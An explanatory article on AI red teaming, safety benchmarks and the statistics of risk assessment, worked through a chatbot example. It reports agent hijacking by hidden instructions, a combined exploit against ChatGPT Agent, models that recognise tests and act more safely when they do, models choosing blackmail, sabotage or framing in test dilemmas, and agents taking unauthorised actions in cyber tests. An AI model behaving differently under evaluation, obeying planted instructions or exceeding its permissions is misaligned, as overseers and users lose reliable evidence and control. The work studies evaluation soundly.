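# Red teaming, safety metrics and the credibility of AI risk assessment

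## What are red teaming, safety metrics and AI risk assessment?

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for ways to make an AI system fail or cause harm. AI companies also use safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with fixed scoring rules. Testers run the same benchmark on many models to get comparable scores. These scores are the most familiar safety metrics, which are numerical measures of how safely a model behaves. In a risk assessment, a company or government uses red teaming results and benchmark scores to estimate what harm a model could do and how likely and severe that harm would be, and to judge whether the precautions are good enough to let people use the model.

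Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit.

### One chatbot, two tests

Suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bills and faults. The chatbot can look up customer records, and it must never reveal one customer's private data to another. Before launch, the engineers give it records of made-up people and try to make it reveal them.

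They start with a small safety benchmark, which consists of a fixed list of 200 questions and a rule for scoring the replies. The questions ask, in various wordings, for somebody else's address or phone number, and a reply fails if it contains any detail from another person's record. A script puts all 200 questions to the chatbot, and two replies fail, or 1%. Next month the company can run the same list on an updated chatbot, or on a rival supplier's, and compare the results.

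Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a benchmark of how well models resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would succeed against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The firm keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It is harder to judge how much such a score proves about a model's behaviour outside the test.

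Then the broadband company brings in a red team. Five people spend an afternoon testing the same chatbot without a list to work from. They know what they are after, and they can change their approach after every reply. The chatbot gives away an address in six of their 40 conversations. The attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts judged to have drawn out the unwanted behaviour, is therefore 15%. That figure depends on somebody deciding whether a street name without a house number counts.

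Each of those six conversations contains a jailbreak, which is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. The company's safeguards include the chatbot's training to refuse such requests, a filter that scans outgoing replies for addresses, staff who read the logs, and the power to ban accounts. The engineers ran both tests with the filter off to see how the chatbot behaved without it, so the 15% describes the chatbot in a state that customers will never encounter.

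The 1% failure rate describes 200 questions fixed in advance, while the 15% rate describes what five particular people managed in an afternoon, so neither figure corrects the other. To decide which should worry it more, the company needs a threat model, which states who might attack and with what aim, skill, access and resources. One plausible attacker is a jealous former partner with an ordinary account and a free evening. Another is a fraud gang with its own software, a thousand accounts and several months. The red team's afternoon of testing is decent evidence about what the former partner could do, but weak evidence about the gang.

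Developers of large models publish results like these in a system card, a document that reports a model's capabilities, tests and risks at release. But details of how a company reached its results "can be scant", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s.

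*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board review for the Pentagon, describes a war game that failed. In May 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet spent four days gaming their planned operation at Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set their rulings aside. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank. The answer was vague and nobody made a plan, and American carriers did appear there in the battle. The Board contrasts this with a US Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in the Navy's own missile submarines since the early 1970s. That team answers to a senior official who is outside the submarine programme's chain of management and has the power to order fixes.

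Computer security took up the method at about the same time. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted Honeywell to strengthen Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, then set out to break into it and succeeded, as they explain in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). Their 1974 report already uses the name "tiger team" for a group of expert testers, though Majumdar and colleagues place that term in the 1990s. It also states the main limit of the method: such a team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made the same point about AI, that a null result, meaning a test that finds no failure, is evidence of safety but never proof.

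Red teaming spread quickly once it reached AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI when few people outside research had used a language model. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. A 2023 US executive order made the practice part of federal policy and required developers of powerful models to share their red-team results with the government. The government has since rescinded that order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes.

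"Red team" has a looser meaning in AI than in computer security, where a red team tries to get into a specific network. In AI, as CSET observes, many people use the term for any group that tries to get unwanted outputs from a model, and the field has no agreed best practice. Majumdar and colleagues object that this use is too narrow, because red teams in the older sense challenged the plan itself, ideally before anyone had built anything. Such a team at the broadband company might never have used the chatbot, but it would have asked why a program that answers questions about bills needs to see home addresses.

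### Who does the testing

In-house staff usually do the first red teaming. They know the system, they can start before it is finished, and they can see things that the company won't show outsiders for legal or commercial reasons.

Contracted experts bring knowledge that the company lacks. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon's report on its own models, lists Deloitte for biological risks, Nemesys Insights for radiological and nuclear risks, and ActiveFence, which has over 150 specialists in AI safety and content moderation. In one exercise, eight specialists split into two teams, received two scenarios, and drafted and refined threat plans over six hours.

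Some researchers test a product without any arrangement with its maker. They may be academics, security professionals or hobbyists, and they generally have only the access that any customer has. Some companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who find and report flaws. Gray Swan has run 19 public red-teaming competitions so far and uses the submitted attacks in its own tests.

Government bodies are the newest group to take up red teaming. Institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-known example, use it as part of their model evaluations.

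Outside evaluators are people or organizations, not employed by the developer, that test a model or review its safety evidence. They include contracted experts, uninvited researchers and government testers. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. NPR reports that Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. People dispute how independent outside evaluators are, since many depend on the developer for access or money.

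### From a test result to a decision

A risk assessment begins with a hazard, which Bengio and colleagues define as any event or activity that could cause harm. For the broadband company, the hazard is the chatbot giving a customer's address to a stranger. Their definition of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the company has to estimate both.

The company first estimates likelihood. It expects 100,000 conversations a month and guesses, based on calls to its phone line, that one in a thousand will come from somebody trying to get another person's details, or 100 attempts a month. At the red team's success rate of 15%, 15 of them would succeed.

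Now add the safeguards. The testers replay their six successful conversations with the filter on, and it blocks four. That leaves two leaks in 40 conversations, or 5%, and the estimate drops to five leaked addresses a month:

100 attempts × 5% = 5 leaks

This estimate is less reliable than it looks. The number of attempts is a guess based on phone calls, and red teaming cannot improve it. The 5% is based on two conversations and comes from people who were trying hard, so an ordinary snoop may well succeed less often, while the fraud gang could succeed far more often.

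The company has to estimate severity separately, because testing the chatbot reveals little about it. Most leaked addresses would cause annoyance, but leaking the address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband could get her killed. The company should also consider uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means. The chatbot adds little danger if a public directory lists the same addresses, but it adds a great deal for the woman in hiding, because no directory lists hers.

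After the assessment, the company decides whether to release the chatbot, hold it back, or fix it and test again. In practice, AI developers fix and retest more than once. They can also release a model to only some people, as OpenAI did in late 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI gave the model its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical", and limited access to vetted security customers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Checks can also begin before the public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

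Suppose the broadband company fixes the chatbot, and the red team tests it for another afternoon and finds nothing. How reassuring this is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If a sound chatbot would always pass such a test and a leaky one would pass half the time, the ratio is 0.5. If the company initially thought the chatbot was equally likely to be leaky or sound, the null result should halve the odds that it is leaky, from 1:1 to 1:2. The probability of a leak-prone chatbot is then one in three, which may still be too high for the woman in hiding.

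The developer of an AI model has usually been the one to check that the remaining risk is acceptable. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Ahmad and colleagues claim that red teaming enhances "public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments". People who make such claims often conflate three things that can exist separately.

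Trust is a state of mind, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing or person trusted. A customer can therefore be wrong to trust something or wrong to distrust it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has pressed this distinction since her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, takes trustworthiness to consist of competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. She thinks people should aim to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what is not, rather than aim for "more trust".

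Air Force testers concluded that Multics was not certifiably secure. Karger and Schell report that Honeywell then put out a press release falsely stating that the problems were all fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. A reader who believed it would have trusted Multics more, even though the system was no safer. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's paper, which credits outside testers with reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Removing a conflict makes the testing more trustworthy only if the conflict was real; otherwise it changes only what people think of the testing.

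The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in 1995 as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. Legitimacy in this sense depends on people's perceptions, as trust does, but it belongs to a community more than to one person. For a risk assessment, it makes sense to also require that those affected have good reason to accept it as a basis for decisions. The broadband company's customers might grant that its engineers are competent and honest but still question the company's right to settle on five leaked addresses a month.

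Now suppose the company publishes what the red team found before the fix. A customer reads that the chatbot gave away addresses in six of 40 conversations, and she rightly trusts the chatbot less. But she also learns that the company paid people to look for problems and chose to tell her what they found. A company that tested only for show would probably not have done that. So she has some reason to trust the testing more, and to give more weight to a later report that the team found nothing. If a journalist had found the same six conversations in a company file, she would have had reason to trust both the chatbot and the testing less.

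## What can a safety benchmark prove?

The broadband company can give its list of 200 questions to a new engineer, who should get roughly the same failure rate as the last one. It can also compare versions and suppliers, and decide before the test what rate it will accept, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. All of this is harder to do with an afternoon of red teaming, which is the main reason companies and regulators want numbers.

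MLCommons, an industry consortium, has built a benchmark around such a threshold. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that the benchmark grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by the share of their answers that break its rules, with Excellent requiring 0.1% or less. No system had reached that level when the benchmark came out. The test has more than 24,000 prompts for each language (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps the rest private for official grading.

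A threshold as low as 0.1% needs a long list of prompts, and a little arithmetic shows why.

### What a clean score rules out

Suppose a model passes all 300 prompts in a benchmark. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass each prompt with probability 0.99 and all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with such a rate would pass all 300 prompts less than 5% of the time.

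The general version, called the rule of three, is that after n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications.

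By this rule, it takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is below MLCommons' 0.1%. If the broadband company's chatbot passes all 200 questions next month, the company can rule out failure rates above 1.5%. With 100 attempts a month, the chatbot could still leak one or two addresses each month.

### How far a clean score should shift belief

An upper limit is useful, but a release decision usually depends on comparing two possibilities, that the chatbot's failure rate is dangerous or that it is acceptable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how much a clean score helps distinguish between them. Kaur works for a security firm, APIsec, but any reader can check the algebra by hand.

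Call the dangerous failure rate p and the acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction below 1. If r is 0.5, the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one. The dangerous model passes a single prompt with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. The acceptable model passes them all with probability (1 − rp)^n. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

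likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the dangerous model would pass all 520 about 0.5% of the time and the acceptable one about 7.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.073. Passing every prompt is therefore strong evidence that a model is the acceptable one. Somebody who started with even odds should now see only a 7% chance that it is the dangerous one. Kaur measures such shifts in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, and this shift is 3.8 bits.

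If the dangerous rate is instead 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%, the dangerous model would get a clean score 59% of the time and the acceptable model 77% of the time. The ratio is 0.77, so a clean score lowers a 50% chance of danger only to 44%. The tester has learned almost nothing from the same work, because most dangerous models would also have passed.

An acceptable model with a failure rate of 0.5% will fail about 2.6 times in 520 prompts on average, so it will rarely finish with no failures. A tester who sees two or three failures should compare that count with the 5.2 that a dangerous model would average, rather than treat any failure as a bad sign.

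Turned round, the formula gives the number of prompts that a model must pass without a failure to shift the odds by a chosen amount. These are Kaur's figures, with the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one:

| Dangerous failure rate | To halve the odds of danger | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
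| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine which column matters. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator should allow the release only if the odds of danger fall to 1 in 100, so it needs the last column.

Kaur assumes that no one could afford more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that budget, a clean score can halve the odds only if the dangerous rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. A budget of a million prompts would lower that threshold to 1.4 in a million. But independence is probably a tighter limit than money, because a program can write a million prompts in a day, and a great many of them will be near-copies.

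Whether anyone should worry about failures this rare depends on how often people try to cause them. At one failure in 100,000 attempts, the broadband company's chatbot would leak an address about once every 83 years. At the same rate, a model that received a million requests a day for help with a weapon would give that help ten times a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) partly overcomes the limit. A benchmark normally records only whether each answer was good or bad, but a model's answers vary between runs, so a request that the model refuses today might succeed once in a thousand tries. The researchers measured that probability for each prompt, then extrapolated from how quickly the highest values rose as they added prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of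 the true risk 86% of the time. Tenfold errors are large, but a clean score on the same 900 prompts would have given only an upper limit of 1 in 300.

Kaur also asks when one failure outweighs a clean score. The two carry equal weight when the dangerous rate is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], or 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Below that rate, the single failure weighs more. At a dangerous rate of 0.001%, it provides almost exactly one bit and a clean score provides 0.004 bits. Above 0.13%, the clean score weighs more, which Kaur offers as a sign that benchmarks deserve more credit than their critics give them. At a dangerous rate of 1%, the clean score provides 3.8 bits and the single failure 2.8.

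That comparison overstates the value of a clean score. If a dangerous model fails 1% of the time, it should have failed about five times, so even one failure is evidence that the model is acceptable. A clean score and a single failure support opposite conclusions only when the dangerous rate is below 0.27%, and within that range the clean score outweighs the failure only above 0.13%.

### How long are the real test suites?

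Kaur then audited eight widely used test suites. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit measures how much a test of that length could show, regardless of how good its questions are.

The suites are good at detecting common failures. If a model has a 1% failure rate, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean score to 5% or less, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 prompts, but the longest suite has 2,100. A model with that rate would get a clean score 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

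Comparing two models takes more prompts than clearing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a tester needs 3,679 prompts for each model. The eight suites' chances of detecting that difference range from 15% to 59%, so a small gap on a leaderboard may be due to chance. XSTest, at the low end with 250 prompts, checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, at the high end, is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither tests for harmful answers.

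Kaur concludes that people who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected, and this seems right for common harms. A chatbot that mishandles one request in fifty has about a 0.2% chance of handling 299 prompts without a failure. The test takes minutes, and almost any of these suites will clearly show a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 8%.

Even so, the true figures are somewhat worse than the audit's, because the assumption of independence does not hold for real benchmarks. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will tend to handle the others. Suppose that the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and that answers within a family are only slightly correlated, at 0.1. The prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, according to a standard survey formula that Kaur applies.

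Developers seldom publish enough for readers to make such corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a stock refusal. That gives a failure rate between 0.3% and 3.1% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, which was the number that mattered because a user receives one response. Researchers are not much more careful. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

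### Do the prompts resemble real use?

These calculations describe only how a model behaves on prompts like those in the test. Suppose the broadband chatbot never gives out an address when someone asks for one, but reveals it whenever someone asks where the engineer is due to visit. None of the 200 test questions mentions engineers' visits. The company could write another 20,000 questions in the same style, get a perfect score and still miss the leak. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have the same weakness, because they depend on the test prompts and the real ones coming from the same source.

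Kaur compared AdvBench and another list of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages sent to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real messages. This difference is weak evidence that the benchmarks are unrealistic, because most chatbot users aren't trying to cause harm, and a list of harmful requests should look different from their messages. A comparison with real attackers' messages would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

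A benchmark can also give the wrong weight to each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how often people make that kind of request. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large set of real conversations, requests of the first kind made up 0.05% of the total and requests of the second kind 5.9%. Multiplying these out gives about one failure in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 in 100,000 for sexual content. (Their table prints a lower figure for sexual content, but it doesn't follow from their formula.)

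A less frequent failure can be the more harmful one. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or only on pass rates, and just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. In a pass rate, revealing the address of a woman in hiding counts the same as revealing any other address. The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for kinds of harm their makers had already thought of.

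### Does a pass reflect safety?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. This is often doubtful for safety benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a leaderboard that combines five sets of prompts into one score. Four of the sets could plausibly measure how consistently a model refuses harmful requests. On three of those four, models passed between 92% and 94% of the prompts on average, so the scores do little to distinguish one model from another.

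The fourth set is HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%. To test whether a general tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which of 81 models passed which prompts, the team hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were clearly better when they allowed for three separate tendencies: refusing direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Because copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 prompts and chemical or biological harm for 56, a model that recites copyrighted text on demand can score worse than one that helps with chemical weapons.

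Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly. For refusal, bias and spotting unsafe content, the rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ran in opposite directions. The team doesn't blame the benchmarks for this, because a word like "bias" may cover several things that don't vary together. Even so, someone's choice of model may depend on which bias benchmark they happened to read.

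Some safety scores measure general ability. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore announce that its new model is less biased when it has only become better at reasoning.

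Refusal scores have a different flaw, since a model that refused everything would get full marks. The models with high refusal scores tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, where the right response is to help, so neither score is very informative without the other.

A model may also pass because its training data included the test, which researchers call contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten guardrail models, which screen prompts or replies for harmful content. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts, compared with prompts from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. But some of what looks like contamination may be sensitivity to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that models often fail a question in its original wording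 and then get a paraphrase right, which memorisation can't explain. Either way, a model's score on one set of wordings is a poor guide to how it will handle others.

Private test sets, such as those of MLCommons and Gray Swan, help against contamination, but they help less when a developer trains a model on cases that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers did this on purpose. Their test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on thousands of similar dilemmas, with well-reasoned responses, reduced this to about 3%, but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits that looked nothing like the dilemmas. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect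 without making it much rarer.

In the same study, the team trained another copy of the model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This copy did as well on the test as the first, with a small fraction of the training data, and it also did better on the audits. So the same low score can come from a real improvement or from practice on the test, and only a different kind of test could show which.

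### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell that they are being tested, even if they have never seen the test's questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models transcripts from safety tests, ability tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. The researchers regard these scores as an upper limit, because a model might not notice a test unless asked.

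Many models mention being evaluated without being prompted. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than earlier models. Its Mythos 5 card from the same month adds that such awareness is ["not always verbalized"](Anthropic).

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on the same 200 HarmBench requests, with and without an added sentence about the setting. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These results don't fit the simple explanation that models behave well only when someone is watching, but they show that a few words about the setting can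 shift a safety score by about a third.

*SayDo* (2026) describes tests in which models controlled a simulated robot. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If that pattern is general, simulated tests make models look safer than they are. But the model wasn't always cautious when it suspected a test. In one episode it wrote that the scene was a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, but then wrote that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

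If a model can recognize tests, a clean score could be much weaker evidence of safety than the number of prompts suggests. Kaur points out that a model might settle on one way of behaving as soon as it detects a test. Its answers to 100,000 prompts would then all reflect that one choice, and further prompts would add almost no evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that test recognition could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

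Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert misbehaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The paper argues that developers should narrow their safety claims wherever behaviour may differ between tests and real use. For example, a developer could claim that a model refused harmful requests under recognisable test conditions, but would need other evidence to claim more.

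In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime. The company declined to publish the full results, according to a passage of the system card that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

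## What does adversarial testing add to benchmark scores?

If the broadband chatbot leaks addresses whenever someone asks about engineers' visits, and none of its 200 benchmark questions is about visits, the company won't find the leak by rerunning the benchmark. A red teamer who happens to ask about a visit and sees a street name in the reply can drop her other plans and ask more questions about engineers.

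### Searching for the worst case

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much difference adversarial testing can make. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. Someone can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material that it will read. The agent in these tests ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and the best attack in a public test suite hijacked it 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then used some of the suite's tasks to develop attacks for this model. On the tasks they had held back, their best attack worked 81% of the time.

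Newer work shows the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against hijacking, first with a fixed set of attacks and then with attackers who could watch the results and revise their attacks. The defences with the best scores on the fixed set still failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive attackers.

A red team also looks for the worst case, while a benchmark usually reports an average. CAISI tried to make its agent do five malicious things, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A company can learn little from the average success rate of 57%, because the five tasks differed widely in both success rate and consequences. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

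Even a very low attack success rate can be a problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of successes against each model also kept rising roughly linearly, so the participants were not running out of ideas when the competition ended.

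None of these figures is a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed. The participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and few real attackers would have either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Combining weaknesses

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported safe answers to about 99% of prompts in a fixed jailbreak test. In another test, the model ignored 99.5% of the irrelevant or malicious instructions planted in made-up web pages.

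CAISI red-teamed the product that same month and found two security weaknesses of a kind familiar from ordinary software. Its team first thought that other parts of the product's design made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but then got past those protections by combining the two weaknesses with a hijacking of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

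These details come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and OpenAI had an interest in reporting a quick fix. CAISI (2025) confirmed in a short statement that it had helped OpenAI identify security issues, but gave no figures of its own.

A benchmark that tested each weakness separately would have recorded no harm from either. It couldn't realistically test every combination, because 50 minor weaknesses make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. People who understand how a product works can pick out the few combinations worth trying, but they need to understand the ordinary software around the model as well as the model itself. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a review of published work found no case of a conventional computer-security red team exploiting an AI component. The paper also says AI red teams could do better by examining that surrounding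 software. CAISI's team had expertise in both AI and conventional computer security. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its job as imitating real attacks on whole systems.

Open-ended tests can also reveal behaviour that test designers did not anticipate and that a fixed list of questions with a scoring rule would not record. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) describes the AI Security Institute's tests of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions, such as creating fake identities and targeting real software developers. The institute identified no real-world harm.

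### What a successful attack proves

If a red team makes a model fail and can reproduce the failure, it has shown that the model can fail in that way. No number of runs without the failure can disprove this.

Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a red team would wrongly report a reproduced failure one time in 100, perhaps because it misjudged the output, but would almost always succeed against a model that can fail. Its report then multiplies the odds that the model can fail by about 100. A clean run, like a clean benchmark result, hardly changes those odds when failures are rare.

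But "this model can fail" is a much weaker claim than "this model is dangerous". Almost any model can fail if someone tries hard enough, and a single failure doesn't show how often it will happen. To compare a dangerous model with an acceptable one, Kaur extends the formula for clean benchmark scores to cover red teaming. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, then:

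likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Kaur works through two cases with made-up rates. In one, a red-teaming campaign would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable model 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. If the dangerous model failed on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

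In the other case, the campaign would break a dangerous model 90% of the time, but it would also break an acceptable one 85% of the time. A campaign that finds nothing then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five such campaigns together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single campaign in the previous case. The attack success rate against dangerous models is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two methods on its own.

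The gap matters just as much when the attack succeeds. The likelihood ratio is then q₁/q₀, which is 9 in the first case and only 1.06 in the second. A red team that can break nearly every model will prove that many failures are possible, but its successes will barely help identify which models are worse.

In these calculations, a whole campaign counts as one trial. The broadband company's five testers had 40 conversations, but they learned from each one, so Kaur would count their afternoon as one trial. A second trial needs different testers who haven't seen the first team's notes.

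The company could estimate q₁ by giving several new teams the old chatbot, which it knows to be leaky, and counting how many find a leak. Researchers call this a positive control. Kaur says that AI developers often build models suitable for this purpose but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone already agrees is acceptable. If the real target behaves better when it recognises a test, the positive control will make a null result look stronger than it is.

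### The same models with and without attack

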